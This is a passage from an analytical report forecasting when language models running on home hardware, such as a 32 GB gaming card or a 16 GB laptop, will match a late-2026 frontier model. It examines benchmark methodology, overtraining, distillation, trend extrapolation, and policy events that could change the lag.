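These gaps don't matter for questions an older frontier model could already answer, which include many everyday ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million single questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3 percent, but it needs far more memory than a gaming card has. Qwen3-32B, which fits on a gaming card, handled 69.5 percent, and Qwen3-8B handled 57.5 percent.

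The headline figure of 88.7 percent overstates the accuracy a user would get in practice, because it counts a question as answered if any of the local models got it right. If 20 models guessed independently on a multiple-choice test with ten options, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time. To reach the headline figure, a user would need to know in advance which model to ask each question.

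The standard for chat questions is also fairly low. A local model passed if GPT-4o judged its reply at least as good as one from the open-weight Qwen3-235B. This test is reasonable for rewriting an email, but a judge without a reference work can miss a false detail in a fluent reply. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions with known answers, gpt-oss-120b got 73 percent right in computing and mathematics but only 36 percent in arts and media. It passed on 93 and 85 percent of chat questions in those fields, respectively.

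The share that local models can handle grew from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025. Part of the growth comes from larger machines, since the 2024 figure is for Llama 3.1 8B and the 2025 figure is for a model about fifteen times its size.

Search can supply many of the facts a small model lacks. *Archi* (2026) describes an assistant with document search for CMS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. Its best version with an open-weight Qwen model fell short of GPT-5.5 but matched GPT-5.3, which was about four months old. That version ran on data-centre chips, so the result may not carry over to a home machine. Repeated searches gave better answers than a single search but took longer, and at home every retrieved page also takes up memory in the KV cache. Search doesn't help when the user is offline, or when the model doesn't search for a fact it lacks.

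### Choosing tests for a forecast

1. Describe the job, including how long it takes, which tools the model may use and whether a person checks the result. "GPT-5 at home" is too vague, because AgentFloor gives different answers for short and long tasks.
2. Choose tests with the same demands. If users will have search, turn it on for both the local and the frontier model. If they will be offline, add a test of rare facts such as Li's.
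3. Use scores for the old frontier model and the local model from the same tester, with the same agent program. Red Hat's and Vals AI's scores, for example, aren't strictly comparable.
4. Drop tests on which either model scores close to the minimum or maximum. A few points there can correspond to a large difference in ability, or to none.
5. Include at least one test whose questions are private or newer than the local model. If the lag is longer on that test, give it more weight than the public ones.
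6. Test the quantized version that will run at home, at a reasoning setting its owner would put up with. On SWE-rebench, a leaderboard for programming agents, gpt-oss-120b solved nearly twice as many tasks at high reasoning effort as at its standard setting.
7. Calculate a separate lag for each ability the job needs. If the job needs all of them, the longest lag sets the date, and averaging them would make the forecast too early.

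## How much of the lag overtraining explains

Overtraining shortens the lag if it lets a model that fits on a home machine match an older frontier model sooner. How much sooner depends first on how long developers have trained their small models.

### Tokens per parameter since 2022

The table combines training lengths listed by Epoch AI with developers' own figures for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and the two models from 2026.

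| Model | Released | Training tokens | Per total parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | up to 18 trillion | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 14 trillion | 519 | 519 |
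| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 14 trillion | 438 | 438 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, including images | 30 | 950 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose almost a hundredfold in the two years between Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B. Since then, models that fill a gaming card's memory have had between about 400 and 1,100 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend. Epoch AI estimates that the ratio in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models have about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

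That estimate counts active parameters, so part of the growth comes from the move to mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, so a typical expert sees only a small share of the text. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens come to 400 per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall. When all parameters are counted, Kimi K2 has fewer training tokens per parameter than Chinchilla. The Chinchilla formula doesn't directly apply to either ratio, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models.

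A single training-token figure for a whole family of models can also overstate the ratio for some of them. Alibaba said that it trained the Qwen2.5 models on a dataset of "up to 18 trillion tokens", and Epoch AI attributes all 18 trillion to the 32B model. If that model saw only half the dataset, its ratio would be 277 tokens per parameter. The amount can vary widely within a family. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, the 12B version on 12 trillion, the 4B version on 4 trillion and the 1B version on 2 trillion. Assuming 14 trillion for all of them would overstate the 1B model's ratio sevenfold. Alibaba gives one figure, 36 trillion, for every Qwen3 model, which would put the 0.6B version at 60,000 tokens per parameter. That is possible, since Liquid AI used an even higher ratio for its 350M model.

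Some developers publish computing time but no token count. OpenAI said that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could have processed roughly 100 to 200 trillion tokens, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The model has about 5 billion active parameters, so this would be at least 19,000 tokens per active parameter, or 850 per parameter counting all of them. The true number of text tokens may be lower, because the hours may include reinforcement learning.

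### Turning extra text into time

An 8B model trained on 26 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 70B model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, according to the published Chinchilla constants. Training compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. The overtrained 8B model's equivalent compute is therefore that of the 70B model, which is (70/8)², or about 77, times the compute of an 8B model trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

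Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5 times a year since 2020. If overtraining multiplies equivalent compute by m, and frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

time gained = ln m / ln g

For m = 77 and g = 5, this gives 2.7 years. The answer changes a lot with the constants. The matching model has 36 billion parameters instead of 70 billion with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, and 31 billion with the Sardana refit to all 47 runs. The table repeats the calculation for the amount of text Llama 3 8B was actually trained on and for Qwen2.5 32B, assuming that the Qwen model was trained on all 18 trillion tokens.

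| Constants | 8B on 26 trillion tokens | 8B on 15 trillion | 32B on 18 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 77× (2.7 years) | 56× (2.5 years) | 28× (2.1 years) |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 20× (1.9 years) | 17× (1.8 years) | 10× (1.4 years) |
| Refit to all 47 Sardana runs | 15× (1.7 years) | 13× (1.6 years) | 7× (1.2 years) |

All these figures use a compute-optimal ratio of 20. Using the optimum each fit implies instead has little effect, changing the 77 to 70 and the 15 to 14.

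The growth rate matters more, because overtraining gains more time when frontier compute grows slowly. Epoch AI puts growth at 4 to 6 times a year, which makes a 20-fold gain worth between 2.2 and 1.7 years. Growth may also slow down. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and chips didn't make up the difference, compute would grow only about 3.6 times a year, and the same 20-fold gain would be worth 2.4 years.

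The conversion also assumes that the frontier improves only through more compute, which is clearly wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by 2 to 6 times a year. At a rate of 3, frontier models gain the equivalent of 15 times more compute each year, and the time gained from overtraining shrinks by about 40 percent. With the corrected constants, the 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens then gains about 13 months, and the 32B model gains about 10. Across the three sets of constants, the gain ranges from 11 to 18 months for the 8B model and from 9 to 15 for the 32B model.

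The estimates also rely on two assumptions that are harder to check. The first is that models with equal loss are equally capable after post-training and compression, although both steps can cancel part of the gain from a long training run. The second is that frontier models have stayed about equally overtrained. If frontier companies have been overtraining their models more over time, their equivalent compute has grown more slowly than their actual compute, and overtraining has saved local models more time than estimated here.

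A reasonable central estimate is that overtraining shortens the lag for a gaming card by ten months. The measured lag is 6 to 12 months, so it might be around a year and a half if developers trained every 32B model at 20 tokens per parameter. Overtraining may still explain half or less of the total shortening, because other causes may each have saved as much or more. The comparison is also artificial, because a developer who couldn't overtrain would have had money left for other improvements.

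### Why the gain happens once

Each extra token adds less than the one before. The next table uses the corrected constants for an 8B model and fivefold annual growth in frontier compute, and doesn't account for better methods.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Equivalent compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 20 | 1× | none |
| 1.6 trillion | 200 | 6× | 1.1 years |
| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 17× | 1.8 years |
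| 150 trillion | 18,750 | 28× | 2.1 years |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 44× | 2.3 years |

Increasing the training text from 15 trillion to 150 trillion tokens shortens the lag by only about four months. No amount of text would shorten it by more than seven months, because the size penalty remains.

If the ratio of training tokens to parameters keeps growing at Epoch AI's rate of 3.1 times a year, each year of growth will save a local model less time. A year of growth saves nearly eight months starting from a ratio of 20, about three months for a 32B model starting from 554, and about two months starting from 1,875. The frontier advances twelve months in the same year, so a rising ratio can't hold the lag steady by itself, even if developers can find enough text to train on.

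Once the ratio stops rising, the lag depends on better methods and on memory growth, which has been slow for a fixed budget. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithmic progress at a fixed model size and a fixed amount of data yields a gain of about 1.6 times a year. That rate applies to a model that has run out of both memory and text. If the frontier gains 15 times a year, as assumed above, and a local model gains 1.6 times, the lag grows by about ten months every year. If the local model gains 3 times a year, the lag grows by about seven months. The gaming-card lag hasn't grown nearly that fast since 2025, so other causes must be adding a great deal to local models' progress.

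Changing the ratio of training text to parameters has produced a one-time gain before. Until 2022, developers followed scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended far more parameters for the same text than the Chinchilla rule. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, the switch to the Chinchilla rule led to smaller models trained on more data. Overtraining does much the same, but for a different reason. The switch corrected a mistake about the cheapest way to train, which developers could do only once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design that language models now use. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla correction. A trend line through those years would have made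 two rare jumps look like steady progress.

The same problem affects *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which found that the highest "capability density" among open models doubles about every 3.3 months. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by its actual number of parameters. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper pointed out that the reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, so training a new model for longer raises its density even if nothing else about it improves.

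The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of how much overtraining contributes. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23B model trained on 1 trillion, which is a density of about 3, or five months of the trend. A 32B model trained on 18 trillion tokens matches a 270B model trained on 1 trillion, which is a density of about 8, or ten months. Longer training can therefore account for several months of a trend that has lasted years, but anyone who extends the trend assumes the same gain will happen again.

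### Three models with the same base

Three models in Epoch AI's data on gaming cards have the same size and start from the same pretrained parameters, so overtraining can't explain any difference between them. One is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, and the other two are built on it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base of the 32B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, its large reasoning model. Alibaba's Qwen team reports, in the description it published with QwQ-32B, that it made that model from the same base by adding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

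The table lists each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from Epoch AI and the first frontier model to score at least as high.

| Model | Released | Score | First frontier match | Look-back lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 September 2024 | 26 | GPT-4o (30) | 127 days |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 22 January 2025 | 41 | o1-mini (43) | 132 days |
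| QwQ-32B | 6 March 2025 | 48 | o1 (52) | 91 days |

The score nearly doubled in under six months with no new pretraining. In that time the frontier moved from models that answer directly to reasoning models. The best local model without reasoning training available on 6 March 2025 was Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored 28. The first frontier model to match it was also GPT-4o, which was 297 days old by then. Post-training on the old base therefore shortened the look-back lag by roughly seven months, from about ten to three. That is close to the estimated ten months gained from overtraining a 32B model.

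The comparison somewhat overstates the gains from post-training. The index contains many mathematics and science problems, where reasoning helps most, and the new models write far longer answers. On GPQA Diamond, the three models scored 47, 62 and 59, so QwQ-32B did worse than the distilled model despite its higher index score. The base model had also trained on up to 554 tokens per parameter, and the same post-training might have worked less well on a weaker base. The comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because all three models have the same pretraining.

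The reverse experiment would compare models of the same size, with the same post-training but different amounts of training text. Springer and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B and found that the last doubling of training text brought no gain after fine-tuning. But those models are much smaller than Qwen2.5 32B, and the result did not hold for OLMo-7B.

### Causes that help local models more than the frontier

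A better method shortens the lag only if it helps local models more than frontier models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to companies with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, and the test works just as well for local models.

Distillation is the clearest case of a method that helps small models more than frontier models, because a small model can learn from a frontier model's outputs but a frontier model has no better model to learn from. It also takes little data. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples for two or three passes. Epoch AI estimates that R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text in Qwen2.5's pretraining. The teacher's developer does most of the computing. Training R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, including 5,000 spent creating its fine-tuning data.

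*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, again Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled version was trained on R1's solutions, about 85 percent of them correct, to fewer than 1,000 old problems from a mathematics competition. It outperformed three models trained with reinforcement learning on many more problems. As the paper acknowledges, the sample counts aren't directly comparable, because R1's solutions reflect R1's own training.

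Distillation works less well as the student model shrinks. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while its distilled Qwen versions scored 62.1 percent at 32 billion parameters, 59.1 at 14 billion, 49.1 at 7 billion and 33.8 at 1.5 billion. An ordinary laptop therefore gains less from distillation than a gaming card does. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. It also warns that frontier companies could keep their best models from the public, which would lengthen the lag for reasons unrelated to overtraining. Frontier companies also distill their own larger models into the ones they sell, so they benefit from distillation too.

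To isolate the effect of reasoning, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had the same teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer each question with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B model trained on the reasoning scored 55.4, slightly above the 53.6 of a 14B model trained only on the direct answers. The 14B model has nearly five times as many parameters and so needs more memory to run.

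When Boizard and colleagues instead compared models that used the same compute, the advantage of training on reasoning mostly disappeared. The reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times as long as the direct answers, so a larger model trained on direct answers usually needed less compute to reach the same accuracy. At 0.5B parameters, reasoning lowered scores on general multiple-choice questions. Where reasoning helped, including it in only a quarter of the training examples captured most of the gain.

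Reinforcement learning helps frontier companies at least as much as small developers, so it is less likely to shorten the lag. In 2025 it mainly stopped the lag from growing. After o1 came out, local model developers who couldn't copy the method would have fallen further behind every month.

Synthetic data, which is text written or rewritten by another model, can also let a small developer benefit from a larger model. Microsoft trained the 14B Phi 4 on about 10 trillion tokens, and says 40 percent were synthetic and another 15 percent were rewritten web pages. Phi 4 scored 28 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 26 for Qwen2.5 32B, with less than half the parameters. It also used about a quarter of the training compute, if the Qwen model saw all 18 trillion tokens. The two models were trained on similar numbers of tokens per parameter, so overtraining doesn't explain the result. But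 Phi 4's advantage may be limited to certain kinds of tests. On LM Arena, where people vote on models' answers, it had 1,258 points and the older Gemma 2 27B had 1,286, although Gemma scored only 20 on the index.

Mixture-of-experts is the main way architecture matters, because it makes large models fast enough to run on a home machine. Frontier companies use it too, so it helps local models more than frontier ones only on machines with plenty of slow memory.

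Scores on Li's factual questions stayed flat while scores on reasoning benchmarks rose over the same period. Li attributes the reasoning gains to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures. This pattern fits with post-training and better data as the main sources of recent progress, though the flat scores could also mean that small models had already filled their capacity for facts.

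### How fast local models catch up

Researchers use *algorithmic progress* to mean the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for published estimates. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score C and fits

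C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b measures the quality of the method. From three generations of Llama models, k averages 0.168. Among frontier models, b has risen by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty is enormous, from 1 to 50 times, mainly because the three generations give different values of k. The calculation leaves out distilled models, so it misses one of the main ways in which small models catch up.

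The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16 times a year across levels, and by about 60 times a year in a weighted average.

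A rate like that could keep the gaming-card lag steady, since the frontier gains roughly 15 times a year from compute and methods together. But it probably overstates the gain on home hardware. The analysis uses reasoning models at their highest setting, so the compute needed for longer answers offsets some of the savings in training. It mostly counts pretraining compute and leaves out the compute used by the teacher model. Newer models may also have had more preparation for the benchmarks in the index.

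Overtraining can't have produced these falls in training compute, because an overtrained dense model uses more training compute than a compute-optimal one with the same loss. Any fall in the compute needed for a given score must come from better data, post-training, distillation or architecture, and those improvements must save more compute than overtraining adds.

Overtraining shows up instead in the price of running a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to late 2025. They counted all the tokens a model used, so that reasoning models with long answers didn't look artificially cheap. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. They estimated that algorithmic progress alone lowered it by a factor of about 3 per year, after restricting the data to open-weight models to limit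 the effect of competition and removing the gains from cheaper hardware.

Part of that threefold progress may come from overtraining, since a smaller model with the same loss takes less compute to run. Epoch AI earlier estimated that overtraining could cut inference compute about fivefold in total. If developers took that gain over three years, it would contribute a factor of about 1.7 a year, or half of the threefold rate on a logarithmic scale. A price forecast that extends the threefold rate for another three years would then count the overtraining gain again, though developers can make it only once.

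Prices also fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones. They fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest. The weak models were already small, so there was less to gain from shrinking them. The same is true of models that fit on an ordinary laptop.

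## Forecasting when a given capability will run locally

Knowing why the lag is short makes it possible to forecast from the causes as well as from the lag itself. Either way, a forecast needs a target that someone can check. Before calculating anything, a forecaster should write down:

1. the capability and the test for it, including the test's version, the tester and the reasoning setting
2. the machine and its price, the number of bits per parameter, and whether part of the model may sit in main memory
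3. the lowest acceptable speed
4. the date on which a frontier model first reached the score.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the example here. Raschka gives its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index as 368, the highest of any proprietary model on 3 December. The question is when a model that good will run on a 32 GB gaming card and on an ordinary laptop. The card is an RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999. It has to hold the whole model at 4 bits, which limits the model to about 42 billion parameters. The laptop has 16 GB of shared memory and a bandwidth of 120 GB per second, like the M4 MacBook Air that launched at $999. If it must generate at least 20 tokens per second, it can run a dense model of about 10 billion parameters.

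The Progress Index has too few dated scores for card-sized models to show a trend, so the calculations below use Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its data end in August 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out. Extending the trend to mid-November gives 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174 for a new frontier model.

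### Adding a measured lag

The quickest way to forecast is to add a published lag to the release date. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for a gaming card gives May to November 2027. The longer lags from r/LocalLLaMA, 17 to 25 months, give April to December 2028. The two ranges don't overlap, so the forecast depends on which lag is used.

Newer data help with that choice. The table uses Epoch AI's capabilities index to calculate how long the owner of a gaming card waited for a match to each frontier model:

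| Frontier model | Released | Score | First match that fits a gaming card | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Phi-4 (131.0) | 6 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | gpt-oss-20b (136.8) | 11 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen 3.5 Flash (144.0) | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (145.0) | 12 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | none in the data by September 2026 | over 16 months |

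Completed waits since the first reasoning models have lasted 11 to 14 months, which would put a local match to Fable 5.2 between October 2027 and January 2028. If o3 is the better guide, the match would come after March 2028. These waits may be somewhat overestimated, because Epoch AI hasn't scored every local model. Its data leave out Qwen3.6 27B, for example, which scored 46 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in April 2026, three points above Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B.

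### Extending the local trend line

Another way is to ignore the frontier and follow the local models. Six models in Epoch AI's data set a new high for gaming cards when they came out: Gemma 2 27B (122.4, June 2024), Phi-4 (131.0, December 2024), Magistral Small (134.2, June 2025), gpt-oss-20b (136.8, August 2025), Qwen 3.5 Flash (144.0, February 2026) and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (145.0, April 2026). A straight line through them is

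score = 123.4 + 12.1t

where t is the number of years since 24 June 2024. The line reaches 168 when t is 3.7, at the end of February 2028. Since local models gain 12.1 points a year and the frontier gains 14, the lag on these lines grows by one or two months every year.

Six points don't determine the line very precisely. Without Gemma 2 27B, the slope falls to 11.1 and the forecast date moves to May 2028. The date depends more on Fable 5.2's score. It is November 2027 at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for that score and August 2028 at the top.

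The index also has to suit the type of curve being extrapolated. Hugging Face's article on laptops extrapolates a doubling every 10.7 months and forecasts a score of roughly 75 by May 2027 for a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. But a score of 47 that doubles every 10.7 months would reach about 102 after a year, which is more than the Intelligence Index allows. Reaching 75 in a year would correspond to a doubling time of about 18 months. Extending a straight line from 10 to 47 over two years by another year gives about 65.

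### Building the date up from its causes

The third method starts from how far behind local models are today and how fast they improve. Suppose the best model for a gaming card is G months behind the frontier, and the frontier's equivalent compute grows by a factor f each year. If the equivalent compute of card-sized models grows by a factor r, the wait for a match to today's frontier is

wait = G × ln f / ln r

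If the two factors are equal, the wait is simply the present lag. If local models improve more slowly, it is longer.

For the middle case, G is 12 months, the age of the frontier score that Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B matched when it came out. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of 3, so f is 15. For local models, published estimates of the yearly gain from better methods, including distillation and post-training, range from about 3 to 16, with a midpoint of 7 on a logarithmic scale. Longer training on text might add a factor of 1.2, and memory adds nothing because the card is fixed. That makes r about 8.4 and the wait 15 months, which ends in February 2028.

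The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values:

| Input | Early case | Middle case | Late case | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better methods on a fixed card | 16 times | 7 times | 3 times | October 2027 to December 2028 |
| Present lag | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | September 2027 to July 2028 |
| Yearly gain from longer training | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | none | January to April 2028 |
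| Yearly growth in frontier training compute | 4 times | 5 times | 6 times | January to March 2028 |

Better methods move the date most, by 14 months. Overtraining moves it by about three months, even though the early case assumes that developers triple their training text within a year. Without distillation or any other outside help, a model that fits on a graphics card might improve by only 1.6 times a year, the estimate for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. The wait would then be almost six years.

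The match would also come about four months sooner on a bigger card with 48 GB of memory, which would hold about 72 billion parameters. This estimate uses the corrected Chinchilla constants and 18 trillion training tokens.

### A range for the card and the laptop

The trend line and the build-up both give February 2028. Both use the same index and mostly the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The recent waits suggest late 2027 or early 2028.

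The real date could be later than the calculated one because the benchmarks test uncompressed models, and 4-bit storage usually lowers quality a little. Local models also do worse on new or private questions. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. If the same difference applies to models that fit on a graphics card, they would match on private tests about four months after they match on public ones.

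The forecast date could be earlier under a looser rule about the machine. In August 2026 the AI entrepreneur Yuchen Jin wrote, in a post republished by traeai (2026), that a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 ran DeepSeek's 284B mixture-of-experts model, V4 Flash, at about 24 tokens per second. At 4 bits the model needs around 150 GB, so most of it must sit in main memory. A July 2026 update of V4 Flash scored 154.4 on Epoch AI's index, about nine points more than the best model in the data that fits on the card alone. Starting from that score and gaining 12.1 points a year, local models would reach 168 in September 2027. A buyer would need much more memory than most gaming PCs have, and memory is expensive now.

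There is perhaps a four-in-five chance that a model held entirely on a 32 GB card will match Fable 5.2 between October 2027 and December 2028, with spring 2028 as the middle estimate. The early date assumes methods keep improving as fast as the highest estimates. The late date allows for slower distillation, or for Fable 5.2 being well above the frontier trend.

The forecast for when a laptop will match Fable 5.2 is less certain, because Epoch AI's data contain no recent scores for models small enough. In November 2026 the best model with fewer than ten billion parameters was up to eight months behind the best one that fits on a graphics card, as measured by the Progress Index. Adding eight months to the present lag gives a wait of 25 months, until December 2028. But small models learn less from distillation. If their yearly gain from methods is 5-fold instead of 7-fold, the wait is 30 months,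 until May 2029. The blogger solresol puts ordinary office computers 26 to 40 months behind the frontier, which would mean they match Fable 5.2 between January 2029 and March 2030. A fair range is late 2028 to the end of 2030, with mid-2029 as the central estimate.

That range applies to reasoning and programming. Without a search tool, a 10-billion-parameter model might not match Fable 5.2's knowledge of obscure facts by then, or ever.

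### How earlier forecasts have done

In June 2026, Dborin published a trend line in which the open-weight lag fell to zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin didn't believe the trend line himself, because his average over 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months.

The trend line was therefore wrong by 93 days, and the flat average by about 50 in the other direction. The best forecast would have been that the gap would not change. In June the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index by yaroslavvb's count, or about 103 days, which is only ten days off. The comparison is rough because Raschka used the Progress Index, a related but different measure. A no-change forecast made a month earlier, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was new and only 64 days behind, would also have given a different result.

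Osman mentions a prediction from December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. He says it came true by March 2026 but names no benchmark. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and no open-weight model of any size had reached that by the end of March. Osman may have been judging by how the model performed in his own work, but others can't check whether the prediction came true without a test agreed in advance.

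Most of the other dated forecasts are not due yet. The table compares some of them with the local trend line:

| Forecast | Made | Date given | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's level on one RTX 5090 (Osman) | mid-2026 | late 2027 | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5's level on a gaming PC (Jin) | August 2026 | by the end of 2027 | September 2027 |
| The mid-2026 frontier on home machines (r/LocalLLaMA) | July 2026 | July 2028 | September 2027 |
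| Fable 5's level on ordinary office computers (solresol) | July 2026 | autumn 2029 | no trend line |

The r/LocalLLaMA date comes from adding its 25-month average lag to June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. All the forecasters who can be compared with the line chose later dates than it gives. Osman called his estimate conservative, and it is about a year later than the line's date. Local hardware may already have reached GLM-5.2's level, but Epoch AI's data end too early to show whether it has.

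If Fable 5's level hasn't reached a 32 GB card by the spring of 2028, the trend line is too optimistic, and the forecast date for Fable 5.2 should move later by at least the length of the delay. A forecaster can check the trend line sooner with o3, which scored 147.1. The line projected that a local model would match o3 in June 2026.

### Events that would break the trend

All three methods assume that companies keep releasing strong small models at about the same rate. Several events in 2026 make that less certain.

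In November the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. According to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

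Longer intervals lengthen the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. If models come out L months behind, and the next one follows I months later, the lag averages

L + I/2

Lengthening the gap between releases from 6 to 12 months therefore adds three months on average, and six just before each new release. L would probably grow too, because a company with less computing power takes longer to train a model.

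The Kimi models are far too big for a gaming card, but the rule could affect smaller models as well, because overtrained dense models take a lot of compute to train. A 32B model trained on 36 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly more than Kimi K2.5's main training run, because Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. But a developer short of chips could save a lot of compute by training its small models on less text, and would lose little capability. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the training text of that 32B model to 18 trillion tokens would set it back by less than two months.

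Limits on distillation are a bigger threat to local models because they affect the input that changes the forecast most. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their blocks on distillation. It says these blocks and the chip rules are delaying models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same pressure from the government and American competitors.

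If the blocks cut the yearly gain from methods from 7 times to 4 times, the middle date for Fable 5.2 capability on a gaming card moves from February to August 2028. The delay might be shorter because developers can instead distil from large open-weight models, the best of which was about three months behind the frontier in early December. But that depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to release large models, and limits on chips and distillation could slow those releases too.

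Companies may also hold back parameters for safety reasons. In August 2026 Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that the company delayed releasing the parameters while it finished safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the delay apparently lasted about two months at most. A delay that short hardly changes a forecast, but a policy of never releasing the strongest models would change it a great deal.

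Evidence from early 2026 suggests that losing a single developer would matter less. Alibaba made the best card-sized model in Epoch AI's April 2026 data, and the next best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 2.6 points lower, or about three months of progress on the local trend line. By November, though, the two leading card-sized models on the Progress Index, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, were both from Chinese developers, so a rule that affected all Chinese companies would do more harm.

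The date would come sooner if a frontier company published a strong small model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b in 2025, or if someone stole the parameters of a closed one. A forecaster should leave such events out of the trend calculation and add them as separate scenarios, each with its own probability. For example, a one-in-three chance of a six-month delay makes the average date two months later but the late end of the range nearly six months later.

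### How long defenders have to prepare

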